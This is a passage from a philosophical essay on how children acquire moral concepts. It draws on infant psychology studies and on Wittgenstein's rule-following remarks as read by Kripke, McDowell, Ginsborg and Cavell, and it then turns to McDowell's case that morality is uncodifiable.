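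A far larger test came from ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that run experiments to a common plan. Lucca, Yuen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories, and 567 of them gave usable results. Only 49 per cent of those who saw the climber chose the helper, about what chance would produce. In the version with a lifeless object, 56 per cent chose the character that pushed it up, which did not differ reliably from chance either. The researchers, who included Hamlin, showed the events on a screen, whereas the original infants had watched a live puppet show, and the change may have weakened the effect. Even so, a result from 567 infants carries much more weight than one from 28, and the hill experiment can no longer be taken as proof that babies are born with a sense of right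 and wrong.

Wittgenstein's view would be only slightly weakened if the effect is not real. Choosing between two puppets based on how they treated a third is a kind of judgment about conduct, but his remarks in §244 and *Zettel* require only that infants respond to other people. The evidence from pointing and helping is stronger on that point.

### Whether newborns imitate

A child who could not copy an adult would be very hard to teach, so imitation seems a good candidate for a natural response. Meltzoff and Moore (1977), in *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates*, reported it in babies of 12 to 21 days. In their first experiment, an adult showed six babies four gestures, including sticking out his tongue and opening his mouth. In the second, 12 babies sucked a dummy during the demonstration so that they could respond only afterwards. Judges watched films of the babies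 without knowing which gesture each baby had seen, and found that the babies made a gesture more often after seeing it. The babies had never seen their own faces, so Meltzoff and Moore concluded that humans have an inborn ability to match what they see to what they do.

Oostenbroek, Suddendorf, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, tested 106 infants at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks. They presented nine gestures, facial expressions and sounds, plus two displays with objects, to compare each response with many alternatives. The infants were as likely to stick out their tongues after seeing something else as after seeing someone stick out a tongue. When the researchers looked at only one age and one or two comparisons, as earlier studies had, the infants sometimes appeared to imitate. Susan Jones had already found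 that four-week-old babies stick out their tongues at flashing lights, which suggests that they do it when anything interests them.

In 2018 Meltzoff and a dozen colleagues replied that the design had eleven flaws, and they argued from a reanalysis of the data that the infants had imitated tongue protrusion after all. In *Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?* (2021), Davis, Redshaw, Suddendorf and colleagues combined 336 results from 26 articles and found a fairly large average effect. None of the 13 differences in method they examined explained why some studies found the effect and others did not, but the researchers' affiliation did. Either certain laboratories know how to bring out the response, or their many small choices in testing and analysis produce the positive results. Neither side can yet rule out the other's explanation, so an argument that depends on newborn imitation is weak.

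Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, thinks that imitation is learned. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) she argues that a baby comes to link the sight of an action with the feeling of doing it because the two keep occurring together. A baby sees its hand while moving it. It cannot see its own smile, but adults constantly smile back at it, and later it sees itself in mirrors. If such links come from experience, different experience should produce different links. In *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System* (2007), Catmur, Walsh and Heyes trained adults to move their little finger whenever they saw someone move an index finger, and the reverse. Afterwards the sight of a moving index finger activated the muscle of the little finger more than that of the index finger. Training can therefore reverse the links in adults, which makes Heyes's account more credible, though the experiment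 does not show how babies acquire them.

Heyes extended the account to feeling in *Empathy Is Not in Our Genes* (2018). A baby in distress hears itself cry, so it comes to link the sound of crying with distress. Later, another baby's crying is enough to upset it. If she is right, even this response to suffering comes from experience. It would still be very different from the behaviour in *Zettel* §540, since a child who finds crying unpleasant might leave the room.

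Heyes thinks babies inherit a bias towards looking at faces, a sociable temperament and an unusually powerful capacity to learn. But she rejects the assumption that a skill must be inborn if no one taught it. For example, parents copy their baby's expressions because they enjoy it, and the baby learns to smile back from this even though nobody is teaching it.

If she is right, Malcolm's comparison with the squirrel is weakened, because he needed the reactions to be instincts. The definition in *Zettel* §541 still holds, because Wittgenstein said there only that the behaviour comes before language and is not the result of thinking. A response that a baby has picked up from months of company meets both conditions, and adults can build on it just as well when they start to teach words. But such a response depends on how other people have treated the baby. An infant in a ward where nobody answered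 its cries or smiled back might never acquire some of the reactions its teachers would later count on.

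## How training lets a learner go on from a few examples

A child who looks where people point and cares when they cry is ready to learn from them. But her teachers can give her only a few examples, and she must then apply a word such as "unfair" to cases none of them mentioned. Wittgenstein saw that people can continue any finite set of examples, or apply any stated rule, in many incompatible ways. Philosophers now call this the *rule-following problem*. He developed it using simple arithmetic, where one would least expect it to arise.

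### The pupil who writes 1004

Ginsborg (2020) points out in *Wittgenstein on Going On* that the example in PI §185 comes late in a long course of lessons. In §143 a teacher writes out the numerals from 0 to 9 for a pupil to copy, perhaps guiding his hand at first, and waits to see whether he can carry on alone. Later the teacher underlines figures to show how the same series recurs in the units and the tens. By §185 the pupil can write the natural numbers and is learning to obey orders such as "+2". The teacher has tested him only up to 1000. When the pupil continues the "+2" series beyond that, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

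The teacher tells the pupil to look at what he is doing, but he doesn't understand. When she says he should have added two, he answers that he thought this was how he had to do it. Or he points to the series and says that he did go on in the same way. Wittgenstein thinks repeating the old explanations would be no use. This pupil naturally takes "add 2" the way other people would take an order to add 2 as far as 1000, 4 as far as 2000, 6 as far as 3000, and so on.

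The pupil's continuation fits everything the teacher has shown him, because her rule and his produce the same 501 numbers from 0 to 1000. She cannot show him his mistake by pointing to 6 and 8, or to 996 and 998, because he agrees about those. More examples would only have postponed the problem. If the lessons had gone up to 5000, another pupil might have changed his step there.

Some rules without breaks are just as strange as the pupil's, so preferring a single unbroken rule to several rules stuck together would not exclude every strange continuation. For the series 2, 4, 6, 8, the formula 2n gives the right numbers when n is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and then gives 10. The formula 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)/12 gives the same first four numbers, because the added part is zero for those values of n. When n is 5, it gives 10 + 24/12, which is 12. This formula has no exceptions and no "up to"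 clause. It looks perverse to us, but a pupil who found it natural could cite the same four examples in its support.

The teacher might try to state the rule more fully by saying, "Write the next but one number after every number", a suggestion Wittgenstein considers in §186. But the pupil may take "next but one" after 1000 to mean 1004, just as he took "add 2". If she explains "next but one", he can misunderstand that explanation too. Each explanation needs to be interpreted in turn, so there is always another one to give. In §201 Wittgenstein states the result as a paradox. Any action accords with the rule on some interpretation and conflicts with it on another, so there is neither accord nor conflict.

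Appealing to what she had in mind does not help the teacher either. In §187 she insists that she already knew, when she gave the order, that the pupil should write 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein doesn't deny it, but he says it means roughly that if anyone had asked her, she would have replied "1002". He compares this to saying of a man that if he had fallen into the water, I would have jumped in after him. The teacher knew what the pupil should write without having gone through all the steps in her mind beforehand.

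### Five cases of "unfair"

Suppose a playground supervisor wants to teach a four-year-old the word "unfair". Over a week, she applies it to five incidents. A boy pushes ahead of a girl at the slide, and she misses her turn. A girl keeps the only ball for the whole break. A boy sharing out eight biscuits takes six. Two children win all of a third child's marbles by changing the rules halfway through. The older children hold on to the swings until the bell rings. Each time, the child who loses out is upset.

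The four-year-old could take the word in at least three ways that fit all five incidents. She might apply it when someone denies a person what they are due, when someone ends up with less than another, or when one child upsets another. How she judges new cases will depend on which meaning she has picked up.

| New case | Denying someone her due | Ending up with less | One child upsetting another |
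|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher gives a boy with a broken arm extra time for his drawing | not unfair | unfair | not unfair |
| A girl wins a race, and the runner-up gets no medal and cries | not unfair | unfair | unfair |
| A shopkeeper pays an assistant less because he dislikes her accent | unfair | unfair | not unfair |

A definition will not fix this. If the woman says that being unfair means not giving people what is due to them, the child may think that what is due to everyone is an equal share, and go on objecting to the extra time. If the woman then says that needs and promises also count, the child has to know how much they count when they conflict. (Whether a longer set of rules could ever be enough is the question of uncodifiability.)

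People agree less about fairness than about arithmetic. Mathematicians, Wittgenstein observes in §240, do not come to blows over whether someone has followed a rule, but brothers and sisters do come to blows over what is fair. People agree about the slide and the biscuits, and about many similar cases, but much less about inheritance or taxes. An answer that relies on agreement will therefore explain how a child learns the plain uses of "unfair" better than it explains the disputed ones.

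### Training, custom and bedrock

Wittgenstein responds to the paradox in §201 in the next paragraph, where he calls it a misunderstanding. We have been giving one interpretation after another, as if each would satisfy us for a moment. He takes this to show that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is "not an interpretation", and that people show this grasp in what they do from one case to the next. He suggests keeping the word "interpretation" for substituting one expression of a rule for another, as the teacher did with "next but one".

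Wittgenstein uses a signpost to explain this way of grasping a rule. In §198 he asks what a signpost has to do with my actions, and answers that other people have trained me to react to it in a certain way. An objector says this explains only how I came to go by the sign, not what following it consists in. Wittgenstein replies that he has also pointed to a custom, since a person goes by a signpost only where there is an established practice of using signposts. Training explains why a walker turns left without stopping to think when the sign points left. Turning left counts as following the sign, and turning right as a mistake, only because the custom exists.

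Wittgenstein adds in §199 that there could not have been just one occasion in history on which one person followed a rule. In §202 he says that thinking one is following a rule is different from following it. If the pupil's impression were the only test, his answer of 1004 would be right because it seemed right to him.

The training is quite ordinary. In §208 Wittgenstein considers how to teach someone who does not yet have the concepts "same" and "regular". The teacher shows him the same colours and the same shapes, and gets him to find and make others. She starts a row of dots and has him continue it. She encourages him, shows disapproval, lets him go his way or holds him back. An objector suspects that she cannot really convey what she understands, and that the learner has to guess the essential part. Wittgenstein replies that with these examples and exercises she communicates no less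 than she knows herself. When the objector asks how the learner can know how to continue the pattern by himself, Wittgenstein answers, "Well, how do I know?" The teacher could give some reasons, but she would soon run out and then act without any.

The pupil is no worse off than his teacher, because she has no complete set of instructions in her head that she can pass on only in fragments. Wittgenstein writes in §217 that when she has used up her justifications, she has reached bedrock and her spade is turned, and she is inclined to say that this is simply what she does. In §219 he says that he follows the rule "blindly", meaning that he does not choose among possible readings. Someone who sees a man push past an old woman in a taxi queue calls it unfair in the same way. If a friend asks why, the witness says that the old woman was there first. If the friend asks why that should matter in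 a queue, the witness may be able to add a little, but not much.

None of this would convince the pupil. It removes the idea that understanding always needs another interpretation, but it doesn't explain why his answer is wrong and not merely different. In §206, Wittgenstein asks who is right if two people react to the same training in different ways. He doesn't answer, though his commentators have tried to, and turns instead to the case of an explorer trying to understand a foreign language.

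### Whether agreement makes an answer right

Saul Kripke, an American logician and philosopher, gave the problem its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines that he has never added numbers as large as 57, and that he answers 125 when someone asks him for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" he has always meant "quus", where x quus y equals x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If so, he should answer 5 to keep using the word as before. All his earlier sums fit both meanings. He can't settle the matter by citing instructions he once gave himself, because the sceptic can raise the same doubt about the words in them. He also can't appeal to how he was disposed to answer, because people are disposed to make mistakes, and a disposition shows what he would say, not what he should say. Kripke concludes that no fact about a person considered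 in isolation makes it true that he meant addition.

Kripke responds by asking when other people are entitled to say that someone means addition. A teacher says this of a child once the child's answers agree with hers often enough. If somebody persistently gives bizarre answers, the community stops treating him as able to add. Kripke expressly rejects defining the correct sum as whatever answer most people would give, though many readers take this to be his view. But on his account the verdict on a pupil depends only on what other members of the community are inclined to say, so their agreement settles whether the pupil has followed the rule.

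McDowell thinks that if we start from bare inclinations, we can never explain what makes a response right or wrong. McGinn, in *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground*, explains that McDowell aimed this objection mainly at the British philosopher Crispin Wright, but it applies to any view on which a response is correct because most people share it. On such a view, nothing guides each person when they respond, so no single response is correct or incorrect in itself. From many such responses we can learn what people tend to do, but not what anyone should do. The consequence is worse with moral words, because a woman who said that her village treated its widows unfairly would be wrong as soon as most of her neighbours disagreed.

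McDowell thinks a signpost itself shows the way to people who have learned to use signposts. He rejects the assumption that started the trouble, that a signpost is a lifeless piece of wood until someone interprets it. It would be only a piece of wood without the practice of using signposts, which gives it its meaning, but people trained in that practice can follow the sign without checking how most others would read it.

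McGinn doubts that this is as harmless as McDowell says. In §218 Wittgenstein mentions the idea that a rule is like rails running invisibly to infinity, which he treats as a mythology. If understanding "+2" settles every later number in advance, it is hard to see how McDowell has avoided this idea. McGinn points to §141, where Wittgenstein discusses a picture of a cube that clashes with a particular way of using it. He explains the clash by saying that people in general apply the picture differently, not that the picture itself requires anything of someone trained to use it. I think §189 also favours McGinn. In it, Wittgenstein lets us say that an order "completely determines" each step, but he uses this to mean that certain people's training leads them all to take the same step. McDowell can keep the commonsense phrase as long as he doesn't use it to explain why they agree.

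Ginsborg argues that 1002 simply fits what the pupil wrote before, and that he can recognise this without naming any rule. She calls this *primitive normativity*. In her view, Kripke and McDowell both wrongly suppose that seeing that 1002 is right means seeing that it agrees with a rule one has already grasped. The child in Wittgenstein's remarks is still learning, and he comes to grasp the rule by continuing the series. Ginsborg quotes Wittgenstein's remark in *Zettel* that such exercises form "a substratum" for the meaning of algebraic rules. A child who learns "red" from examples has the same sense of what fits. So, presumably, does a child who feels that "unfair" applies to her brother's third turn on the swing, long before she can say what it has in common with the biscuits.

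Ginsborg's account is the most convincing description of how learning begins. But the pupil in §185 feels just as sure that 1004 fits after 1000. Ginsborg can say that it doesn't fit, as we all would, but he would say the same about 1002. To explain why he is the one who is mistaken, she needs either the custom he was being taught or a kind of fit that holds whatever anyone's custom is, and the second begins to look like the idea that a rule fixes every step in advance. Kripke seems right that a learner's inner state alone supplies no standard, and McDowell seems right that majority agreement doesn't supply one either.

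### Cavell's teacher

In §217 Wittgenstein writes that he is *inclined* to say "This is simply what I do". Cavell stressed the word "inclined" in "The Argument of the Ordinary" (1990), his reply to Kripke. Bax explains in *Guiding or drilling?* that a teacher who feels this inclination need not act on it. She can tell a struggling pupil, "Do it my way or leave my sight", and Cavell thinks some communities do treat people like that. But she can also try a different approach or starting point.

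Cavell's reply shows that Kripke was too quick to conclude that the pupil is excluded once explanations run out, though it doesn't explain what makes 1002 right, since a patient teacher also thinks that 1004 is wrong. The point about exclusion matters more in ethics than in arithmetic. A girl who calls it unfair that only the boys may stay out late is going on differently from her parents. They might think that she hasn't understood the word, but she may have noticed something they have missed, which they won't find out if they send her to her room.

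In *The Claim of Reason* Cavell prefers the word *initiation* to "teaching". A father points to a cat and says "kitty", and his small daughter does the same. He knows only that she made a sound, perhaps closer to "kiddy", which he accepted with smiles and hugs as what he had said. A week later she strokes a piece of fur and says "kitty" again. Cavell thinks her father should be pleased, though he might be disappointed that she has not learned the word after all. Without such leaps, Cavell writes, "she would never have walked into speech". She will learn to use the word as her father does if she keeps making these leaps and he keeps responding to them.

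As Bax describes it, initiation requires something from both the child and her father. The child must be able to follow naturally, for example by laughing at what amuses her father or comforting those he comforts. She must also *want* to follow, and prefer a smile to a frown. Her father must treat what she does as an attempt to do what he does. Bax thinks the child's trust comes naturally but the adult's trust in the child sometimes does not.

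A parent teaches more than he intends, because he serves as an example even outside lessons. Cavell says that when a parent tells a child "I promise I'll take you tomorrow", she begins to learn what trust is, and what he does the next day shows her what it is worth. If the love a child receives is mixed with intimidation, she will learn to call that mixture love and will look for it later. Burbules and Smeyers (2002), in *Wittgenstein, the Practice of Ethics, and Moral Education*, describe a woman in her sixties who still remembered dropping a cup while washing the dishes as a girl. Before she could cry, her mother threw another cup on the floor and said that it didn't matter. The girl learned something about forgiveness that she could apply to many other situations.

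### Feeding the meter

Learners also extend words beyond the kind of case they first met, which Cavell calls *projecting* a word into new contexts. After learning to say "feed the cat" and "feed the lions", we understand at once when someone talks of feeding a parking meter, feeding film into a camera or feeding someone's pride, though no one taught us a rule that covers all these uses.

Cavell considers whether it would be tidier to replace "feed" with a general verb like "put". We could say that we put coins in the meter, but we would lose the difference between feeding something into a machine and dropping it in, and "putting something into his pride" doesn't mean anything. "Feeding the meter" keeps a connection with the older use of "feed", because the meter needs a regular supply to keep going.

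This freedom has limits. Cavell says you can feed peanuts to a monkey and pennies to a meter, but you do not feed a monkey by stuffing pennies into its mouth. The word has to suit the new context, and if other people cannot see how it does, the speaker has to show them. The rule "+2" allows exactly one correct next step, whereas nobody is obliged to say "feed the meter", though anyone who does must be able to rely on others to understand.

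Moral words seem to grow in the second way. A child first hears "cruel" when she pulls a cat's tail. Later she hears it applied to a remark, and then to a silence. When the shop assistant with the accent calls her wages unfair, she might explain the word by comparing herself to the girl at the slide, who also lost her turn for no good reason. If she called it unfair that water is wet, her friends would expect an explanation or assume she was joking.

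A competent person also sometimes does not know how to go on. Burbules and Smeyers describe someone who fills his pocket with change in the morning and gives fifty cents to each beggar he meets until it runs out. Then he meets a beggar sitting outside a liquor store, and he can no longer rely on habit to know what generosity requires. They compare this with meeting the same beggar while his child is watching, when he has to consider what he will teach her as well as what he owes the man.

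### Guiding or drilling

Wittgenstein often calls training *Abrichtung*, a word German speakers normally use for training animals. Bax discusses critics such as Manfred Frank and Seyla Benhabib, who fear that if upbringing forms the self, a person becomes a cog in a social machine and cannot think for herself. Wittgenstein's record as a village schoolmaster does not ease this fear. *Training, Transformation and Education* (Bakhurst 2015) recalls that Wittgenstein once hit a boy so hard that the boy collapsed, and that a parent told him he was no teacher but an animal-trainer.

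Bax thinks "guiding" is a better word than "training" for how adults teach children. Adults build on reactions the child already has and on her instinctive trust in them. They cannot drill her in everything she learns, since they are often unaware of what they are passing on. And the purpose of teaching is for her to eventually carry on alone. Bax grants that some things can be learned only by drill, but denies that these are a model for the rest of learning.

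Her argument depends more on Cavell than on Wittgenstein, whose language is harsher. But §208 supports her, because there Wittgenstein distinguishes teaching that applies only to the examples given from teaching that "points beyond" them. A boy who had memorised the five playground incidents and could repeat "That was unfair" about each would have learned almost nothing, even though the drill had succeeded. Drill is still useful at the start, as when parents make children say "thank you" many times before the children feel any gratitude.

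If using a word requires mastery of a practice, it is puzzling how a beginner who has not yet learned the practice can take part at all. Williams answers that adults lend the beginner their mastery. When a child says "ball" while he and his mother look at a ball, he does not yet have the background needed for the concept, but his mother does, and by treating his sound as the name of the thing she lets it work as one. In *Blind Obedience* (2010), from which Bakhurst quotes, Williams calls this a "courtesy" that masters of a practice extend to the learner. It is easy to recognise in moral teaching. Suppose a three-year-old shouts "Not fair!" when he only means that he wants more cake. His father answers that the boy's sister had none yesterday, treating the shout as a claim that needs a reason. After enough of these exchanges, the boy starts to look for reasons himself.

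Bakhurst agrees with the philosopher Sebastian Rödl that Williams's idea of training doesn't adequately describe what happens between parents and infants. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had complained more bluntly that Wittgenstein says nothing intelligible about how training could teach a creature that doesn't already have a mind. Bakhurst draws on the psychologists Lev Vygotsky and Michael Tomasello, who give the child a more active part. According to Tomasello, children can share attention and aims with another person from around their first birthday, but become comfortable with the norms of a group only at about three. By then, a child has spent about two years doing things *with* people. The idea of courtesy survives this criticism, because a partner can still be far more competent than the child, but both the adult and the child contribute.

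### What children do with the norms they learn

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested whether young children understand that there is a right way to play a game they have just learned. In two studies, an experimenter taught each 2- or 3-year-old a simple game and played it with them. Then a puppet, worked by a second experimenter, asked to join in and made a mistake. In control conditions, the puppet did the same thing in a setting where it was not a mistake. The 3-year-olds protested against the mistakes in the language of rules, and to some extent the 2-year-olds did too.

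The controls make it unlikely that the children merely disliked what the puppet did, and the puppet's mistake did not harm them. *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms* concludes that very young children do not think conventional norms apply only when they themselves are affected. The children had learned the game by playing with an adult, and they went beyond those examples by applying its rules to a newcomer. Grueneisen (2019) notes that preschoolers can pick up arbitrary rules just by watching adults, and that they object to violations in general terms, such as "That's not how it's done!" This is close to the teacher's reaction at bedrock, and the children reach it with little drill.

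It is less clear what the protests show about morality. In *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) question how much one can infer from protests about a child's understanding of norms. A child might object because the puppet had not done what she expected, without thinking that it *ought* to have done something else. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* raises a different doubt. The rules of a game define it, so someone who moves a chess piece wrongly is no longer playing chess, whereas a person who shares unfairly is still sharing. Knowing how to play a game does not prepare a child for norms that people negotiate as they go along.

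House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020) offer better evidence about sharing in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*. They compared eight very different societies and measured how much people's choices benefited others. Adults' choices followed what others in their society judged to be the correct norm. Children's responsiveness to unfamiliar norms developed in a similar way in all eight societies. As this responsiveness grew in middle childhood, children's choices began to differ between societies.

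*Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020) reports a similar pattern for punishing selfishness. The study covered 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. Children began in middle childhood to punish people who had been selfish towards others, and this behaviour developed similarly in every society.

Children protest at a puppet's mistake several years before they share as their society expects, perhaps partly because sharing, unlike protesting, means giving up some of what they have. Toddlers, too, found it hardest to help when they had to give up something of their own. The results from the eight societies fit Wittgenstein's picture of a common human readiness that different customs shape differently, though two changes that happen at the same age need not be cause and effect. Children who are ready to follow norms don't necessarily know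 which norms are good, so where adults think it right to keep nearly everything for oneself, children could learn that just as readily.

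## Moral understanding without a complete set of rules

The philosopher John McDowell held that no finite set of rules captures everything a morally competent person would judge correctly, a claim philosophers call *uncodifiability*. A child who learned the word "unfair" from a few playground incidents may later use it to judge wages, wills and divorces well. McDowell denied that this requires general knowledge that she or a philosopher could write down, although it seems to. If he was wrong and a complete code exists, people could apparently learn morality from it whatever their natural reactions and upbringing.

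### Virtue as a sensitivity

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, starts with the virtuous person rather than with principles of right conduct. A kind person reliably does what kindness requires. She acts because the situation calls for it, not from blind instinct like a lioness defending her cubs, so on each occasion she must be aware of what the situation calls for. McDowell calls this awareness a *sensitivity* to what situations require, and compares it to perception. He counts it as knowledge because it is reliably correct. The kind person does not need the word "kind", and may think of comforting a colleague simply as "the thing to do".

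McDowell then argues that this sensitivity is the whole of the virtue. A man who visits a sick neighbour to improve his own reputation does not show kindness. Someone who acts kindly does so only because the situation requires it. If her seeing this fully explains what she does, the explanation needs nothing more, such as a separate desire to be good.

A truly kind person must also be sensitive to people's rights. Suppose a woman has promised her spare room to a lodger, and her brother will be upset if he cannot have it. If she noticed only her brother's feelings, she would wrongly give him the room, even though the lodger has a right to it. By the same reasoning, a truly kind person must be sensitive to everything else that can matter morally. McDowell concludes that nobody fully has one virtue without having them all, and that "kindness" and "fairness" refer to aspects of one complex sensitivity.

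It seems that two people could see the same requirement and only one act on it. McDowell, following Aristotle, replies that a competing desire has clouded the other person's view. A soldier who weighs the danger against his duty, and finds that his duty weighs more, shows self-control but not yet courage. For the courageous soldier, the duty "silences" the danger, so that here and now he does not see the risk as a reason to run at all. This is a very high standard. Many people who keep a promise at some sacrifice feel the sacrifice as a reason against keeping it, and it seems harsh to say that they have not quite seen what the promise requires. But McDowell's case against codes does not depend on this standard.

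### A friend asks for the truth

McDowell thinks it quite implausible that any reasonably adult moral outlook fits into a set of general principles. On his view, if virtue is knowledge, it is unlikely to consist of principles that the virtuous person applies to particular facts, for example by reasoning that she should comfort Tom because one should comfort a friend in distress and Tom is one. However carefully someone drew up a code, he argues, she would meet cases where applying it mechanically struck her as wrong, and often not because she had changed her mind. Aristotle had already said that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests calling him the forefather of *particularism*, the family of views that deny that moral judgment depends on principles.

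He does not work through an example, but one is easy to construct. Ruth asks her friend Daniel for his honest opinion of her novel, which he thinks is bad. Daniel might follow the rule that you tell friends the truth when they ask for it. But Ruth is asking five minutes before she has to read from the book to a full hall, when the truth would only ruin her evening. So Daniel adds an exception for truths that would hurt a friend and that she cannot use.

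Then a friend who is dying asks Daniel whether the doctors have given up hope. The answer will hurt and she can do nothing about it, but it is her own death and she should be told if she wants to know. He decides that his exception does not apply to matters that are a friend's own business. A third friend asks whether her husband has lost his job. That is her business too, but the husband told Daniel in confidence and plans to tell her himself on Sunday. An exception for confidences seems right until Daniel learns that she is signing a mortgage on Friday.

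Each time, Daniel can see that his rule gives the wrong answer, though he could not have listed the exceptions beforehand. Applying the exceptions also takes judgment, since he has to decide which truths a friend can use and what counts as her own business. He could avoid exceptions with the rule that one should tell the truth whenever honesty and friendship together require it, but that rule would not help anyone who did not already know when they require it.

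These cases do not prove that the list could never end, since someone might add fifty clauses and arrive at a code that nobody could fault. McDowell does not prove it either. He relies mainly on how implausible a complete code seems to someone without a prior commitment to rules. In a note he adds that any universal formula recommended by general considerations will contain terms that raise hard cases of their own. This makes a complete and usable code unlikely, though not impossible.

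McDowell proposes instead that the competent person notices the right things. Suppose a man misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. His concern for his friends and his awareness of the trouble explain what he did. But if he had also promised the host he would come, that promise could have moved him too, so we would still need to know why the trouble stood out to him. McDowell calls this *salience*. A person's idea of how to live shows in which facts she sees as salient, and she cannot replace that idea by ranking her concerns in advance.

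### Whether judgment without a code can be rational

Rationality requires consistency, so Daniel may seem to be acting on a whim if he tells one friend the truth, is evasive with another, and can't give a rule that separates the two cases. McDowell calls the demand for such a rule a prejudice, and uses Wittgenstein's number series to argue against it.

In arithmetic there are rules to follow, such as "add 2". Everything Wittgenstein's pupil has written up to 1000 fits 1004 as the next number as well as 1002. People tend to picture understanding such a rule as having a mental mechanism that reliably produces the right numbers. But the pupil's answers so far don't establish that he has such a mechanism, any more than they establish what he will write next, so supposing that he has one gives us no better reason to expect 1002. McDowell wants to change our idea of what our confidence in the next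 answer rests on, not to make us worry about that answer.

A physiologist might be able to predict the pupil's next answer from his brain. McDowell replies with a variation in which the pupil writes 1002 and 1004 as expected, but feels that mere habit has taken over his hand and that he is no longer going on in the same way. The physiologist's prediction would be correct, but we also expect the pupil to see *why* 1002 comes next, and the mental mechanism does not help explain that expectation either.

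McDowell draws a better account of our confidence from Cavell's 1962 essay "The Availability of Wittgenstein's Later Philosophy". Public Seminar's *Remembering Philosopher Stanley Cavell* (2018) describes the essay as a ruthless critique of David Pole, an early commentator on Wittgenstein. Pole thought that language was a game made up of conventional rules, so changing a rule meant playing a different game. Cavell replied that neither rule books nor a grasp of universals (the general properties words supposedly stand for) can guarantee that we will all project words alike into new contexts. We mostly do because we share "routes of interest and feeling", a sense of humour, and a sense of what is outrageous, what is similar to what else, what counts as a rebuke and what as forgiveness. Cavell sums this up as "all the whirl of organism Wittgenstein calls 'forms of life'". He writes that human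 speech, sanity and community rest on this and nothing else, and he calls the vision terrifying.

McDowell describes the terror as a kind of *vertigo*. If only shared responses keep our practices consistent, it can seem that we aren't really going on in the same way and that our subjective reactions merely happen to coincide. To escape this feeling, people adopt what McDowell calls "a consoling myth", in which rules are rails that exist independently of anyone's practice and a mechanism in the mind keeps us on them.

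A proof in arithmetic compels people to accept its conclusion only if they already see each step as another case of the same thing. So arithmetic also depends on shared responses, although this is harder to notice because everyone agrees. If that dependence does not make arithmetic irrational, it alone cannot make Daniel's judgments irrational.

Daniel's judgments may still be controversial, and when his arguments run out he may say to a critic, "But don't you see?" McDowell rejects the prejudice that either someone could in principle find a formula to settle the dispute, or there is nothing to see and people simply have to decide what to say. Daniel can still appeal to reason by describing the case in a way that draws attention to the mortgage, or by discussing what keeping confidences is for, even if this does not compel agreement as a proof would. The right view can also be hard to reach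 because selfish fantasy distorts what people see.

McDowell thinks the cure for the vertigo is to stop trying to judge our practices from outside them. Nobody can be wholeheartedly engaged in a practice and also detached enough to ask whether all of it is an illusion. He admits that this cure is not simple.

McDowell also thinks his view explains better how people learn from a few examples. If moral competence meant having a hidden formula, a pupil would have to guess it from her lessons, which he calls "a leap of divination". On his view, she and her teachers share a human nature and a form of life, and teaching makes her sensitive to new kinds of similarity. He admits that this is remarkable, but it is less mysterious than guessing a formula that her teachers cannot state either.

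The comparison with arithmetic answers an objection to moral judgment without a complete set of rules, but it doesn't show that any such judgment is correct. McDowell concedes in a note that mathematics has no hard cases, whereas disagreements in ethics show that people share the "whirl of organism" only in part. This is a large concession, because the shared background is then less help when two thoughtful people disagree about whether to break a confidence.

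### Second nature

In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell explains how this sensitivity fits into the natural world. He argues that human nature includes the *second nature* people acquire through upbringing. Human beings are born mere animals, he says, and become thinkers as they mature. He calls this process *Bildung*, a German word for education and the shaping of character. Because second nature is part of human nature, people need no supernatural power to perceive moral requirements. They would need one if nature contained only what the natural sciences describe by laws, since moral requirements would then seem to lie outside it.

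A girl's parents make her wait her turn and notice who has been left out. At first she does it because they tell her to. Some years later she walks into a party, sees a boy standing alone and goes over to him. She sees that someone should talk to him as directly as she would see that he was wet. Without her upbringing, she might have noticed only his jacket. *Second Nature, Phronesis, and Ethical Outlooks* describes *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, as one example of second nature. McDowell extends the idea of second nature to all thinking that responds to reasons. *The Engaged Intellect*, a review of his later essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes his view that this kind of reason sets humans apart from other animals but cannot be separated from their animal nature.

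McDowell denies that we can derive moral conclusions from our biology. In "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995) he imagines a wolf that acquires reason. Wolves need to hunt in packs, but this wolf can step back from its inclination to join in, and may wonder whether to idle through the hunt and still take a share of the prey. Telling it what wolves need does not settle the question, because it can ask why the needs of wolves in general should decide what it does. A person can likewise ask why her natural sympathy should decide what she does.

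Second nature explains how people can learn moral requirements and still see them directly. But a slave-owner's contempt for his slaves may also be second nature, and feel just as immediate to him. So McDowell needs a way to tell a good upbringing from a bad one.

### Promises are not moves in a game

Cavell discusses rules in Part Three of *The Claim of Reason*, where he examines what people do when one challenges another's conduct. One of his targets is "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955), in which the American political philosopher John Rawls defends utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare overall. Critics had objected that a utilitarian would break a promise whenever this did slightly more good than keeping it.

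*Autonomy Here and Now* (Arviv, 2010) explains Rawls's distinction between two kinds of rules. Some rules only summarise how people have decided similar cases before, and anyone may reconsider them. Others define a practice, as the three-strikes rule helps to define baseball. Nobody could strike out without the game, and a batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would make people happier has misunderstood the game. Rawls thought promising was such a practice. Someone who makes a promise gives up the right to decide whether to keep it by weighing general welfare, though a utilitarian can still defend the practice as a whole by its benefits.

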